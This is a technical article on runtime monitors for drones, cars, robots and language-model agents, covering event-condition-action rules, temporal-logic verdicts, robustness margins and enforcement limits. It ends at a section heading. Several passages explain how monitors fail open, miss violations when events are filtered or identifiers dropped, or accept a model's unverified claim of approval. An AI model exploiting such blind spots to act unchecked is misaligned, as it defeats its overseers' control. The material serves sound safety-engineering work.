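# Runtime Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems with Events, Triggers, Conditions and Actions

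## What a runtime monitor is and how its rules are built

A runtime monitor is a component that observes a running system and checks whether its behaviour stays within a stated description of normal operation. The system can be a drone, a driverless car, a vision model that inspects welds, or a language-model agent, which carries out tasks by calling software tools. The monitor receives events, which are time-stamped records of observations such as a sensor reading, a model output or a tool call. The ordered sequence of events received so far is the trace. The monitor checks the trace against a specification, a precise statement of the required behaviour, and returns a verdict of satisfied, violated or not yet decided. Some monitors then only write to a log, while others can take control away from the AI. Many monitors draw on runtime verification, a research field that began with conventional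 software and took its name from a 2001 workshop.

### What testing before release leaves open

A developer could in principle prove before release that no possible execution of the system breaks its specification. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (Cassar, 2018) gives the usual reason why this does not scale: the number of states a program can be in explodes as the program grows, which makes proof exponentially harder. A monitor avoids this problem because it analyses only the current execution. However, a run without violations is weak evidence about runs that have not happened.

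Ordinary testing covers only a sample of a system's possible executions, and that sample is a small fraction when the system has many configurations. *Run-Time Monitors Design for Adaptive Radar Systems* (Cox, Coutino and colleagues, 2023) calls rigorous validation of radars that reconfigure themselves in operation "challenging, if not infeasible", and each hardware or software upgrade raises the problem again. For robots, what testing misses has more to do with their surroundings. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI-controlled robots, points out that laboratory trials commonly restrict the objects, the workspace, the length of the task and the contact with people. Deployed robots encounter degraded sensors, communication delays, software changes and people who behave unpredictably.

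A learned model also has an error rate that its developers know about in advance. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, a paper led from the French aerospace and defence company Thales, observed that models in the recent literature seldom exceeded 99% accuracy. At ten predictions a second, 99% accuracy still means 360 wrong outputs an hour. Kaakai and Raffi do not find this alarming in itself, because aircraft engineers design systems so that no single failure leads to an accident. A model that keeps failing is more dangerous, because the longer it fails, the more likely it is that another fault will occur at the same time. This argument assumes that the system can tolerate any single failure, which may not be true of a cheap drone with one camera. Where the assumption holds, the argument is a good reason to write monitoring rules that look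 for persistent failures.

Regulators now also require checks after release. In June 2026 the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless vehicles, which requires in-service performance monitoring and reporting in addition to testing, according to Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026). The legal term "in-service monitoring" covers more than runtime monitoring. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in the European Union, defines it as data that the manufacturer and others gather as evidence of safety in the field. Analysts can study such data long after the drive, whereas a runtime monitor has to reach its verdict during the drive. The monitor's logs may later become part of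 the manufacturer's evidence.

### Nominal operation and the operational design domain

Nominal operation is the range of states, inputs and behaviour for which engineers designed and tested a system. The operational design domain (ODD) is the part of this range that concerns the system's surroundings. It consists of the operating conditions, such as weather, place and speed, in which the makers intend the system to work. A car with a failing brake on a dry, empty road is inside its ODD but outside nominal operation.

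The European regulation sorts traffic situations similarly. Nominal scenarios are the reasonably foreseeable, non-critical situations that a car meets within its ODD. Critical scenarios include rare edge cases and conditions such as heavy rain or low sun glaring into the cameras. Failure scenarios involve a broken component, though the regulation lets a car continue normal operation after a failure if it preserves the minimum level of safety. A car can therefore leave nominal operation without being in danger, so a monitor's designer has to decide which departures deserve a response.

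An ODD description can be long. Under the draft UN regulation, manufacturers had to state geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and the other road users expected, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For robots, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds the tools, the payload, the object classes and the ways the robot may touch things. A label like "indoor operation" is too broad, and validation with one gripper does not carry over to another.

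A monitor's rules must be based on quantities it can measure. Kaakai and Raffi developed such rules for a model that classifies photographs of car-axle welds at a Renault plant. With Renault's staff, they picked the two image properties that most affected the model, brightness and blur, and tested it on artificially altered images to find the range of each in which it performed well. Outside the brightness range, the model's score dropped sharply. The monitor's rules then had to check only whether each new photograph fell inside both ranges. LNE, a French testing laboratory, tried the monitor on 11,000 images. It caught between 90% and 100% of the clearly degraded ones, depending on the type of degradation, but between a fifth and a third of its alarms were false alarms, raised by images with little or no degradation. The test measured how well the monitor recognized degraded images, not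 how well it recognized wrong classifications, which can occur even when a photograph is sharp and well lit. Hand-set ranges also cover only the properties someone thought of. Statistical detectors are meant to catch other problems by flagging out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data.

### Events, conditions and actions

The event-condition-action rule, a common form for monitoring rules, comes from database research of the 1980s. *The Architecture Of An Active Data Base Management System* (McCarthy and Dayal, 1989) describes HiPAC, a project on databases that automatically carry out specified actions when specified conditions arise. The project proposed writing this behaviour as event-condition-action rules.

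*Active Database Systems*, a 1999 survey by Paton and Díaz, uses a railway example to show why active rules are useful. An operator wants to add a coach to a train whenever the number of free seats a month ahead falls below a threshold. With a passive database, she can put the check into every booking program, which duplicates the rule in many places, or write a separate program that polls the database at intervals. Frequent polling puts a heavy load on the database, but if the program polls less often, it may discover the shortage only after the railway has turned customers away. An active rule is kept in one place and runs when a sale occurs.

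Such a rule has up to three parts. The event is what the rule may respond to, the condition checks the context in which the event happened, and the action is the task to carry out if the condition holds. Paton and Díaz give an example close to modern monitoring, adapted from earlier work on air traffic. The event is an update to an aircraft's position. The condition is that some other aircraft is less than 5,000 units from the new position and was more than 5,000 from the old one. The action is a message to the controller. Because the condition compares the old and new positions, the controller gets one message when the aircraft come within the limit rather than one at every update. However, the rule sends no message if the separation lands on exactly 5,000, because neither that update nor the next one satisfies both inequalities.

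The trigger is the kind of event that makes the monitor evaluate a rule. The condition is a test of the current event and the history before it, which must pass for the rule to fire. The action is what the monitor does when the rule fires, such as logging, alerting, blocking or handing over control. AgentSpec, a rule language for language-model agents, follows the same pattern.

The literature also uses "trigger" in other senses. In RTLola, a language for monitors of aircraft and other physical systems, a trigger is the test itself. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a true-or-false stream that signals a violation, and *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (2026) likewise treats the specification as violated whenever the trigger is true. A four-line rule in *Active Monitoring with RTLola* (2025) contains triggers in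 both senses. Its clause `eval @alt` makes the monitor compute a value at each new altitude reading, so the reading is the trigger as defined above. Its line `trigger alt_diff > 10.0` tests whether the altitude jumped by more than 10 between readings, so that line is the condition.

FRET, a NASA tool for writing requirements in restricted English, uses "trigger" in another sense. *Monitoring ROS2* (Perez, Mavridou and colleagues, 2022) explains that a condition in FRET triggers the required response at the moment it becomes true. A condition that stays true for a minute therefore counts as one occurrence in FRET, while an RTLola trigger reports a violation at every evaluation during that minute. Anyone comparing alarm counts from two monitors needs to know which convention each one follows.

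### A worked example

Suppose a drone estimates its position from a camera and from satellite navigation, and receives ten position readings a second. Each reading is the trigger. The condition is that the two positions differ by more than 2 m on three readings in a row. The action is to hover and alert the operator. If *d*ₖ is the difference in metres at reading *k*, the condition is

*d*ₖ > 2 and *d*ₖ₋₁ > 2 and *d*ₖ₋₂ > 2.

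In FRET's notation this is persisted(2, *d* > 2). Perez and colleagues define persisted(*n*, *p*) as *p* holding now and at the previous *n* steps, so three readings in a row need *n* = 2, not 3.

| Reading | Time (s) | Difference (m) | Readings above 2 m in a row | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | – |
| 3 | 0.2 | 2.3 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | – |
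| 5 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 1 | – |
| 6 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2 | – |
| 7 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 3 | rule fires |
| 8 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 4 | condition still true |

The monitor ignores the single excess at reading 3 because reading 4 resets the count. The lasting excess begins at reading 5, and the rule fires at reading 7, 0.2 s later. In general, a rule that needs *n* readings in a row at *f* readings per second adds a delay of (*n* − 1)/*f* seconds. The condition is still true at reading 8, so this trace has two violations under the RTLola convention and one under the FRET convention.

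Requiring three readings greatly reduces false alarms if the errors are independent. Suppose 1% of readings exceeded 2 m by chance. A rule that fired on a single excess would fire about every ten seconds, and the three-reading rule about once in 28 hours. Real errors come in clusters, from fog or a dirty lens, so the actual reduction is smaller, but the operator wants to hear about those clusters. The three-reading rule also never fires on a difference that alternates between 2.9 m and 1.9 m. Paton and Díaz list an event type that counts occurrences within an interval. A rule that used it to detect, say, three excesses in any five readings would catch the alternation. On the trace above, it would fire at reading 6, a tenth of a second sooner, because it still counts the blip at reading 3.

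The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) treats blips in much the same way for cars that park themselves. If a car appears to leave its ODD, for instance because of a temporary error in its estimated position, but proves to be inside it, the car need not enter its stopped safe state and may continue immediately. The clause does not specify how many readings or seconds count as temporary.

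A rule with only an event, a condition and an action is still incomplete. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that each monitored condition also specify the assumption it protects, the signal and its update rate, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the person or component with authority to resolve the problem. The drone rule lacks a deadline and anyone authorized to let the flight resume. Hovering can also be unreliable here, because a drone needs to know its position to stay over one spot, and the rule fires when its two sources of position disagree. Landing may be the better action unless the drone can hold still by other means.

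### Where a monitor attaches

Kaakai and Raffi describe a general layout in which the monitor receives the AI component's inputs and outputs, as well as its internal states through probes in its code or hardware. A separate controller combines the AI's output with the monitor's verdict and releases what they call the "safe output".

A monitor on the inputs, such as the brightness check on welds, can act before the model runs, but it gives no information about how the model will handle a given input. Probes on the model's internals can provide some of that information, but they require access to the model. The Renault monitor used no probes and treated the classifier as a black box.

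A check on an output can be a simple bound, or it can look at how the output changes over time. Kaakai and Raffi distinguish an output that is out of bounds now, one that has begun to oscillate over recent cycles, and one whose trend will carry it out of bounds within the next few cycles. They had results only for the first kind of check. The correct output is often unknown while the system runs, so the monitor needs a substitute. Cox and colleagues wanted to limit a radar's rate of false detections, but a radar has no access to the true positions of its targets. Their monitor therefore estimated how likely each detection was to be real from how smoothly it continued the target's track. In a simulation with 1,000 detections, eight of them false, the monitor needed about 800 detections to confirm with 95% confidence that the false detection rate was below the limit of 1.8%.

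The last chance to catch a bad decision is just before the system releases the action. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* calls a check at this point runtime admission, and the check can allow, restrict, deny or escalate the action. It needs the current state of the surroundings as well as the command, because the same command may be acceptable in an empty workspace but require a lower speed when a person stands nearby. For a language-model agent, the corresponding point is just before a tool call runs.

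A monitor can also watch the whole system, including parts that contain no AI. Perez and colleagues give the example of a small electric aircraft flying in strong wind. If a motor draws more than a set current for 10 seconds while the wind exceeds a set speed, the current must fall back within the next 10 seconds. Otherwise, the aircraft may not have enough energy to reach its destination. The aircraft could violate this requirement even if every autopilot output looked reasonable on its own.

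### Flagging, adaptation and enforcement

Monitors also differ in what they may do to the system, and Cassar distinguishes three roles. A flagging monitor only receives events and reaches a verdict, without changing the system. Cox and colleagues keep to this role for radar, except in highly unsafe situations. An adapting monitor changes the system after recognising a pattern of events. The violation may already have happened, and the change need not undo it, but is meant to reduce its effects or prevent it from happening again. An enforcing monitor can stop or change an operation before it takes effect. To do this, it must act as a proxy between the system and the world, where it can suppress events or insert its own.

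In the drone example, the alert is flagging and the hover is adaptation. By reading 7 the drone has already flown for 0.2 s on a position that may be wrong, and hovering cannot undo that. If the requirement were that no movement command ever reaches the motors while the positions differ by more than 2 m, the monitor would have to intercept commands before they reached the motors and block them at reading 3 and from reading 5 onwards. A monitor that must prevent every violation cannot wait for further readings to rule out a false alarm. Where blocking alone would leave a vehicle without guidance, such a monitor is usually paired with a fallback controller, which is simpler and better understood than the AI and takes over from it.

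A monitor can check an operation synchronously, so that the system waits for the verdict before proceeding, or asynchronously, so that the system carries on in the meantime. Enforcement needs a synchronous check on the operation in question, but flagging can use either kind. Monitors for the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework in which robot components exchange messages, can work either way. ROSMonitoring, one of the tools that Perez and colleagues review, can intercept a message and withhold it if it breaks a property. The monitors that Perez and colleagues generate themselves are asynchronous. They subscribe to the same data as the other components, re-evaluate every rule when a new value arrives, and publish a message if they find a violation, without making the rest of the robot wait.

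A synchronous check adds its own running time to every operation, so its worst-case running time matters more than its average. Perez and colleagues stress that their generated code always finishes in predictable time, whereas the event handlers of another tool, ROSRV, can contain arbitrary code and run for arbitrarily long. An asynchronous check adds little overhead to the system, but its verdict may come too late for a safe response.

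### When no answer comes

A monitor can crash, lose its connection or run out of data. If it gives no answer, a fail-open design lets the system continue, while a fail-closed design treats the missing answer as a violation and either blocks the operation or starts the safe response.

Sometimes the message format determines whether a monitor fails open or closed. The monitors of Perez and colleagues send an empty message to report a violation and send nothing otherwise. A crashed monitor also sends nothing, so the robot cannot distinguish it from a working monitor that has found no violation, and the system fails open. Sending a regular "no violation" message, with a timer that raises an alarm if the messages stop, would let the robot distinguish the two cases.

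A working monitor can miss a failure when data stops arriving. The drone rule runs only when a reading arrives, so if the satellite receiver fails and readings stop, the rule can no longer raise an alarm. A rule triggered by a clock solves this problem. *Automatic Optimizations for Stream-based Monitoring Languages* (2020) gives an example in RTLola. Every second, the rule counts the satellite readings from the last two seconds and raises an alarm if there are fewer than ten. On a drone with ten readings a second, it would detect a failed receiver after one to two seconds, far more slowly than the main rule detects a disagreement. Clocks can also introduce errors. *Type-safe Monitoring of Parameterized Streams* (2026) describes a monitor that averages the distance to each nearby aircraft once a second. If its final test is not synchronized with the averaging, the test can try to read a value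 that does not exist, and the monitor fails with a memory error. The paper presents a type system that detects such errors in the specification.

A designer can also supply a default for a missing value, and that default then determines which way the rule fails. The RTLola tutorial and *Extending RTLola with External Data Queries* (2026) contain nearly the same rule, which warns when a drone is near an obstacle and getting closer. At the first reading there is no earlier distance, so both versions use the current distance in its place. The tutorial checks whether the old distance is greater than or equal to the new one, so a drone that starts up beside the obstacle gets a warning immediately. The 2026 version checks whether the new distance is strictly smaller, so the same drone gets no warning until it moves closer. Elsewhere, the tutorial makes the opposite kind of choice and declares another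 aircraft out of range when its position updates stop. This is sensible if the aircraft has flown away, but the rule fails open if the aircraft is nearby and its transponder has broken.

Failing closed is the cautious option only if the response it triggers is safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that an immediate stop can be hazardous for a robot that is balancing, carrying a load or supporting a person, and lists alternatives including controlled retreat, safe unloading and transfer to a human. It also recommends that designers specify in advance how each monitor behaves when it fails, and that they keep safety-critical protection on the robot so that it still works if a central monitor or remote service fails.

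## What a monitor can conclude from an unfinished run

Even a monitor that works perfectly and receives every event may be unable to reach a final verdict during a run, because many requirements concern the whole run, including the part that has not happened yet. The drone rule avoids this difficulty because it concerns only the last three readings. Researchers in runtime verification have worked out which whole-run requirements a monitor can settle, and how soon.

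### Two requirements in temporal logic

Most of this work uses linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for requirements on sequences of steps. At each step, every basic statement, such as "release" or "approval", is either true or false. LTL combines these statements using *and* (∧), *or* (∨), *not* (¬), *implies* (→) and operators for time.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X *p* | *p* holds at the next step |
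| F *p* | *p* holds now or at some later step |
| G *p* | *p* holds now and at every later step |
| *p* U *q* | *q* holds now or at some later step, and *p* holds at every step before that |

In this notation, "never release without approval" becomes ¬release U approval. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) uses a rule of the same form for C++ programs. These programs initialise their global objects in an undefined order before the main function starts, so a thread that starts during this phase may rely on a lock that does not exist yet. The paper's rule, ¬spawn U init, forbids new threads until initialisation is complete.

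If a release comes before any approval, the run has broken the approval rule, and no later event can change that. If an approval comes first, the run satisfies the rule whatever happens afterwards. Until a release or an approval occurs, the monitor cannot determine whether the run will satisfy the rule.

The U operator also requires that an approval eventually arrives, which the English sentence does not. A system that never gets an approval and never releases anything therefore violates the formula. The weaker formula G ¬release ∨ (¬release U approval) drops this requirement. A monitor gives the same verdict for both formulas on every finite trace, because they differ only on an infinite run in which neither event ever happens.

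"Every request is eventually answered" is written G(request → F answer). Suppose a request has been waiting for an hour. The run satisfies the formula if an answer comes in the next minute and no further requests follow, but violates it if the answer never comes. Every finite trace has continuations of both kinds, even if the system has answered every request so far, because the next request may go unanswered. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, uses the same example and points out that a monitor would need an infinite sequence of events to establish that some request never gets an answer.

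### What a deadline changes

Engineers can make the response rule checkable by adding a deadline, as in G(request → F≤10 answer), where F≤10 means "now or within the next 10 steps". If a request arrives at step 4 and no answer has come by the end of step 14, the run has permanently violated the rule. A monitor still cannot confirm that the run satisfies the rule, since a later request may miss its deadline.

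With the deadline, the response rule is a safety property, as is the weaker version of the approval rule. This means that a monitor can detect any violation after finitely many steps. In a co-safety property, such as "an approval eventually arrives", a monitor can detect after finitely many steps that a run satisfies the requirement, whenever it does.

Deadlines can also be set in seconds. Pnueli and Zaks, in *On the Merits of Temporal Testers*, define versions of "eventually" and "always" that apply to an interval of real time. A monitor for a deadline of this kind needs a clock as well as events, because it must detect when the time has run out and the required event hasn't arrived.

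The deadline changes the requirement, however. An answer after 11 steps satisfies the original rule but violates the new one, so someone has to decide how long a request may reasonably wait. Neither rule matches answers to specific requests. If requests arrive at steps 4 and 6 and a single answer comes at step 8, that answer satisfies either rule for both requests. To match each answer to its request, the events must carry request identifiers and the rule must use them.

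### Three verdicts

The verdicts satisfied, violated and not yet decided have an exact definition, which first appeared in Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart's *Monitoring of real-time properties*. Let *u* be the finite trace so far and φ the formula. The verdict is

- satisfied, if every infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ;
- violated, if no infinite continuation of *u* satisfies φ;
- not yet decided, otherwise.

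A trace is a good prefix if its verdict is "satisfied" and a bad prefix if its verdict is "violated". Bauer and colleagues argue that using only two verdicts would be misleading. A monitor limited to "violation" and "no violation" would give the same output for a run that has already received its approval and for one in which a release might break the rule at the next step.

The definition also makes final verdicts permanent. If every continuation of *u* satisfies the formula, then so does every continuation of any longer trace that begins with *u*. The monitor can therefore stop once it reaches a final verdict.

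Bauer and colleagues give a procedure that turns any LTL formula into such a monitor. It builds one automaton that accepts the infinite runs satisfying the formula and a second that accepts the runs violating it. In each automaton, it marks the states from which an accepted infinite run is still possible. The monitor feeds each event to both automata. When the first automaton can no longer be in a marked state, no continuation can satisfy the formula, and the verdict is "violated". When the second can no longer be in a marked state, every continuation satisfies the formula, and the verdict is "satisfied". The monitor reports a violation at the first event that makes it unavoidable.

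In the worst case, the finished monitor's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. This hardly matters for short rules. The monitor for ¬spawn U init, for example, has only three states, one per verdict. For longer rules, the monitor can track the possible states of the two automata while the system runs, which avoids the second exponential.

The three-valued definition counts every continuation as possible, including ones the system could never produce. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026), a set of lecture notes, instead defines verdicts relative to a model of the system. In one example, the system runs normally for a while, then produces either an error or a harmless signal *r*, and afterwards runs normally forever. Once *r* appears, a monitor that uses the model can confirm that the run will stay free of errors, which no monitor could ever do without the model. This conclusion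 is only as reliable as the model, and an accurate model of a learned controller is hard to obtain.

### Which requirements a monitor can settle

"Not yet decided" can mean either that further events could still decide whether the rule holds, or that no finite continuation of the trace can. Bauer and colleagues call a trace of the second kind an ugly prefix. For the response rule without a deadline, every finite trace is ugly, including the empty one.

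Pnueli and Zaks had already formalised the idea for individual traces. As Bauer recounts, their definition counts a formula as monitorable after a trace *u* if some finite continuation *v* makes *uv* a good or a bad prefix. Bauer and colleagues turned this into a property of the formula alone. A formula is monitorable if it has no ugly prefix:

for every finite trace *u*, there is a finite *v* such that *uv* is a good or a bad prefix.

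All safety and co-safety properties meet this definition, and so do some formulas that are neither. The following classification comes from Bollig.

| Formula | Safety | Co-safety | Monitorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| G *p* | yes | no | yes |
| F *p* | no | yes | yes |
| G F *p* (*p* holds infinitely often) | no | no | no |
| F *p* ∨ G *r* | no | no | yes |

If a formula is monitorable, a final verdict always remains possible, but it may never come, and only one kind of verdict may be possible. For example, F *p* ∨ G *r* could mean "a backup eventually completes, or the system stays in read-only mode forever". A system that leaves read-only mode and never completes a backup violates this formula, but no monitor can report the violation, because a backup could always complete at the next step. The formula is monitorable only because a completed backup would confirm it.

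Conversely, a formula that is not monitorable can still be useful to check. If a designer combines the approval rule and the response rule without a deadline into one formula, every trace becomes ugly once an approval has arrived, so the formula is not monitorable. Its monitor would still catch every release that came before an approval. For catching violations, it is therefore more useful to ask whether a requirement is a safety property than whether it is monitorable, and to split a mixed requirement so that the checkable part has its own monitor.

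Bauer describes a simple way to check whether a formula is monitorable once a tool has built its monitor. If the monitor has an undecided state from which no path leads to a final verdict, the formula is not monitorable. Deciding this from the formula alone can take a lot of computation. Bollig states that the problem is PSPACE-hard, so there is probably no method that is fast for all formulas.

A monitor can still give provisional information about requirements that are not monitorable. Bauer and colleagues mention a four-valued variant, which splits "not yet decided" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". For the response rule, the monitor would output "presumably false" while a request is waiting and "presumably true" when none is. These outputs can change with every event, so they suit a status display better than an automatic shutdown.

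Standard LTL describes infinite runs, but many AI systems perform tasks that end. If the end of a task is an event, the designer can require that no request is open when it occurs. A monitor can then detect an open request at the end of the task even if the requirement sets no deadline, although that may be too late to help the person who was waiting.

### Rules about the past

A monitor that must allow or refuse a pending operation needs a definite answer immediately, and rules about the past provide one. Let O *p* mean that *p* holds now or held at some earlier step. The weaker version of the approval rule is then equivalent to G(release → O approval). The monitor can determine at every step whether the part in brackets is true, because it depends only on events up to that step.

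A monitor can evaluate such a rule without storing the history. Pnueli and Zaks explain that the value of a past-time operator at one step follows from the current values of its arguments and from values at the previous step. For "once", the update is

O *p* now = *p* now, or O *p* at the previous step.

"*p* since *q*" works similarly. It means that *q* occurred and *p* has held at every step after it. It is true now if *q* holds now, or if *p* holds now and "*p* since *q*" was true at the previous step. In both cases the monitor has to store a single bit.

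Let O≤*k* *p* mean that *p* held at most *k* steps ago. To evaluate it, the monitor needs a counter of the steps since *p* last held. The counter starts at *k* + 1. At each step, the monitor resets it to 0 if *p* holds and otherwise adds 1, stopping at *k* + 1 because larger values make no difference. O≤*k* *p* is true exactly when the counter is at most *k*.

Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, uses two such limits in a rule for a language-model agent that responds to computer incidents. The agent may carry out a repair only if approval came at most 6 steps ago and a checkpoint, a saved state to which the system can return, at most 3 steps ago:

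repair → (O≤6 approval ∧ O≤3 checkpoint).

In Ferrando's set-up, every tool request counts as one step and every successful completion as another. Suppose approval completes at step 1 and the checkpoint at step 3.

| Step | Event | Steps since approval | Steps since checkpoint | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | approval completes | 0 | none yet | – |
| 2 | agent requests checkpoint | 1 | none yet | – |
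| 3 | checkpoint completes | 2 | 0 | – |
| 4 | agent requests diagnostics | 3 | 1 | – |
| 5 | diagnostics complete | 4 | 2 | – |
| 6 | agent requests repair | 5 | 3 | permitted |
| 7 | agent requests repair, if step 6 was another event | 6 | 4 | refused |

At step 7 the approval is exactly at its limit and still counts, but the checkpoint is one step too old. The rule is stricter than it may look because a successful tool call uses two steps, so only one such call fits between the checkpoint and the repair. A request that the monitor blocks uses one step, so a blocked request at step 6 would make the checkpoint too old. The approval counter takes eight values and the checkpoint counter five, so the monitor can store any of the 40 combinations in six bits, however long the agent runs.

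The refusal at step 7 applies only to that request. A three-valued monitor for "the agent never requests a repair outside the limits" would return "violated" at step 7 and never change its verdict. If the system used that verdict to block repairs, it would refuse a repair even after a new approval and a new checkpoint. Ferrando therefore evaluates the rule again at each request and keeps the permanent record of violations in the log.

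### Margins for continuous signals

For physical quantities, a yes-or-no answer discards useful information. A drone that keeps 2.1 m from a wall and one that keeps 20 m both satisfy "the distance stays above 2 m". Signal temporal logic (STL) applies real-time versions of "always" and "eventually" to inequalities over numerical signals, such as *d* > 2 for the distance *d* in metres. It can also give a formula a robustness value, which measures by how much the signal satisfies or violates the formula.

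The calculation starts with the inequalities. The robustness of *d* > 2 at one moment is *d* − 2. *And* takes the smaller of two values, *or* takes the larger, and *not* reverses the sign. "Always" takes the minimum over the relevant period, and "eventually" the maximum. For "the distance stays above 2 m" with readings of 5, 3.5 and 2.4 m, the robustness is

min(5 − 2, 3.5 − 2, 2.4 − 2) = min(3, 1.5, 0.4) = 0.4 m.

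A positive value means that the readings satisfy the formula, and a negative value means that they violate it. The size of the value shows how far off the readings can be without changing the result. Here, the result would be the same if every reading were wrong by less than 0.4 m. If the rangefinder can be off by 0.5 m, the drone may already have been too close.

While the run continues, the robustness value of 0.4 m is only the margin so far. Under "always", further readings can lower the value but never raise it. If the next reading were 1.8 m, the value would drop to −0.2 m and could not become positive again, which corresponds to the permanent verdict of violated. Under "eventually", the value can rise but never fall. The drone in the example has come closer at every reading, but the robustness value does not take this trend into account and does not forecast the next reading.

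Between readings, the distance can also fall below every recorded value. Suppose the distance can change by at most 2 m between consecutive readings. Between the readings of 3.5 m and 2.4 m, the drone could have come as close as (3.5 + 2.4 − 2)/2 = 1.95 m. The flight may therefore have violated the rule even though all three readings satisfy it. Faster sampling or a higher threshold would prevent such missed violations.

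Robustness values are harder to interpret when a formula combines different quantities. For example, the robustness of "the distance stays above 2 m and the battery stays above 20%" is the smaller of the two margins, but margins of 0.4 m and 5 percentage points can't be compared directly. The designer has to scale them first, and the choice of scale determines which one counts as smaller.

### When two histories look the same

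The discussion so far assumes that the monitor receives everything the rule refers to. In practice it often receives less, because the designer has filtered out events, removed confidential fields or had no sensor for some quantity. Ferrando states exactly when the remaining information is enough.

Let *H* be the set of histories that can occur in the deployed system. For each history τ in *H*, let *b*(τ) be the correct answer to the monitoring question, and let obs(τ) be the view of that history which the monitor receives. A monitor is exact if it gives the correct answer for every history in *H*. Then an exact monitor on this view exists if and only if, for all histories τ and τ′ in *H*,

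obs(τ) = obs(τ′) implies *b*(τ) = *b*(τ′).

Suppose that an exact monitor exists. It computes its answer from the view alone, so it gives the same answer for any two histories with the same view. Because the monitor is exact, this answer is correct for both, so the two histories have the same correct answer. Conversely, suppose that histories with the same view always have the same correct answer. Then a monitor that returns, for each view, the correct answer shared by all histories with that view is exact.

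In practice, the result is mainly useful for ruling out designs; it does not provide an efficient program for the monitor. A single pair of histories is enough to show that a design cannot work. Suppose an agent handles incidents A and B, and each external report needs approval for its own incident. In one history, approval for A is followed by a report on A, and in another it is followed by a report on B. If the monitor's view omits the incident identifiers, the two histories look the same, but the monitor should permit the report only in the first. A better formula or a larger model would not help. Ferrando produced this failure in a controlled test by erasing the identifiers.

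Filtering can cause the same problem less obviously, because it changes how many steps the monitor counts. Suppose the view in the repair example leaves out diagnostics. If the agent runs diagnostics at steps 4 and 5, makes a blocked request at step 6 and requests the repair at step 7, the checkpoint is four steps old and the correct answer is to refuse. In the filtered view, the checkpoint is two steps old, and the view is identical to that of a run without diagnostics, where the repair is allowed. An engineer who removes diagnostic events to save processing time would therefore loosen the safety rule.

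If the condition fails, the designer can still build a cautious monitor that refuses whenever the view is ambiguous, though it will also refuse some safe requests. Another approach is to add verdicts that reflect the missing information. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds several, including "unknown, but it will never be violated from the monitor's point of view". The monitor returns this when some continuations would satisfy the formula and others would leave it undefined, but none would violate it.

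Ferrando's condition requires the correct answer at every moment, but a late answer is sometimes good enough. Bollig considers systems in which the observer receives no direct sign of an error. In one of them, runs with and without an error produce the same observations forever, so waiting does not help. In another, a visible signal eventually follows every error, so a monitor will detect every error, but detection can take any number of steps. A guarantee of eventual detection is of little use to a system that has to react in time.

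The condition also depends on which histories belong to *H*. If the agent always handles one incident at a time, the monitor does not need identifiers. If someone later lets the agent handle two incidents in parallel, the same monitor becomes unreliable, even though neither its code nor its formula has changed.

### Whether the specification is the right one

All these results take the formula as given, and a monitor can be exact for a formula that does not express what people need. Under the approval rule, a single approval permits every later release, so the monitor returns satisfied after the first approval and stops. If the organisation wanted a separate approval for each release, every later release would go unchecked. Reviewing the monitor's code would not reveal this mistake, because the code implements the formula correctly.

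The results also assume that the reported events are accurate. Ferrando stresses that a model's statement that an action is approved is not evidence of approval, so trusted application code has to establish it. Accuracy is harder to ensure for a vehicle, because a rule that keeps the car away from pedestrians depends on a perception model to detect them. If the model misses a pedestrian, the trace satisfies the rule even if the car gets too close. Ferrando's traces also order events by delivery rather than by timestamp, so if an approval message is delayed and arrives after the repair request, the monitor refuses a repair that someone had approved.

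A rule of the right form also needs suitable limits. Ferrando chose the limits of 6 and 3 steps for illustration and did not base them on what incident responders need. A limit counted in steps also can't reliably express that an approval should expire after ten minutes. An agent that waits overnight for a tool to respond may have taken only two steps since the approval, so the rule would still treat it as fresh in the morning.

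## What a monitor can prevent, and how early it must act

A monitor can reach the right verdict and still fail to prevent a violation, because it cannot control the action or because the verdict comes too late. For software, the main limit is which actions the monitor can hold back. For vehicles and robots, it is usually time, because a moving machine needs room to recover.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

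In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it sees each step of a program just before the step happens and can do nothing except halt the program. A violation of a safety property can always be detected after finitely many steps.

The proof starts from the information available to the monitor. The monitor observes a single run, so it cannot enforce requirements that compare runs. For example, whether a program's output reveals a password depends on what the program would have printed with a different password. The monitor also has no information about the future. If the run so far breaks the requirement, the monitor must halt the program even if a later step might repair the violation, because the program might end before then. Once a run has become unacceptable, the monitor must therefore treat every continuation as unacceptable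 too. It must also reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Any requirement that meets these conditions is a safety property.

In one of Schneider's examples, a policy forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to remember whether the program has read a file, and it halts the program if it later tries to send. In another example, a customer has paid a seller. A monitor can stop the seller's program from doing anything other than delivering, but it cannot make the program deliver, because the program can stop.

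Such a monitor cannot enforce some safety properties either. Suppose no user may wait more than 60 seconds for a file. Halting the program does not prevent a violation, because time keeps passing. If the limit is 60 program steps instead, halting does prevent a violation, because a halted program takes no further steps. This meets the requirement as written, but the user still does not get the file.

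### Monitors that suppress and insert actions

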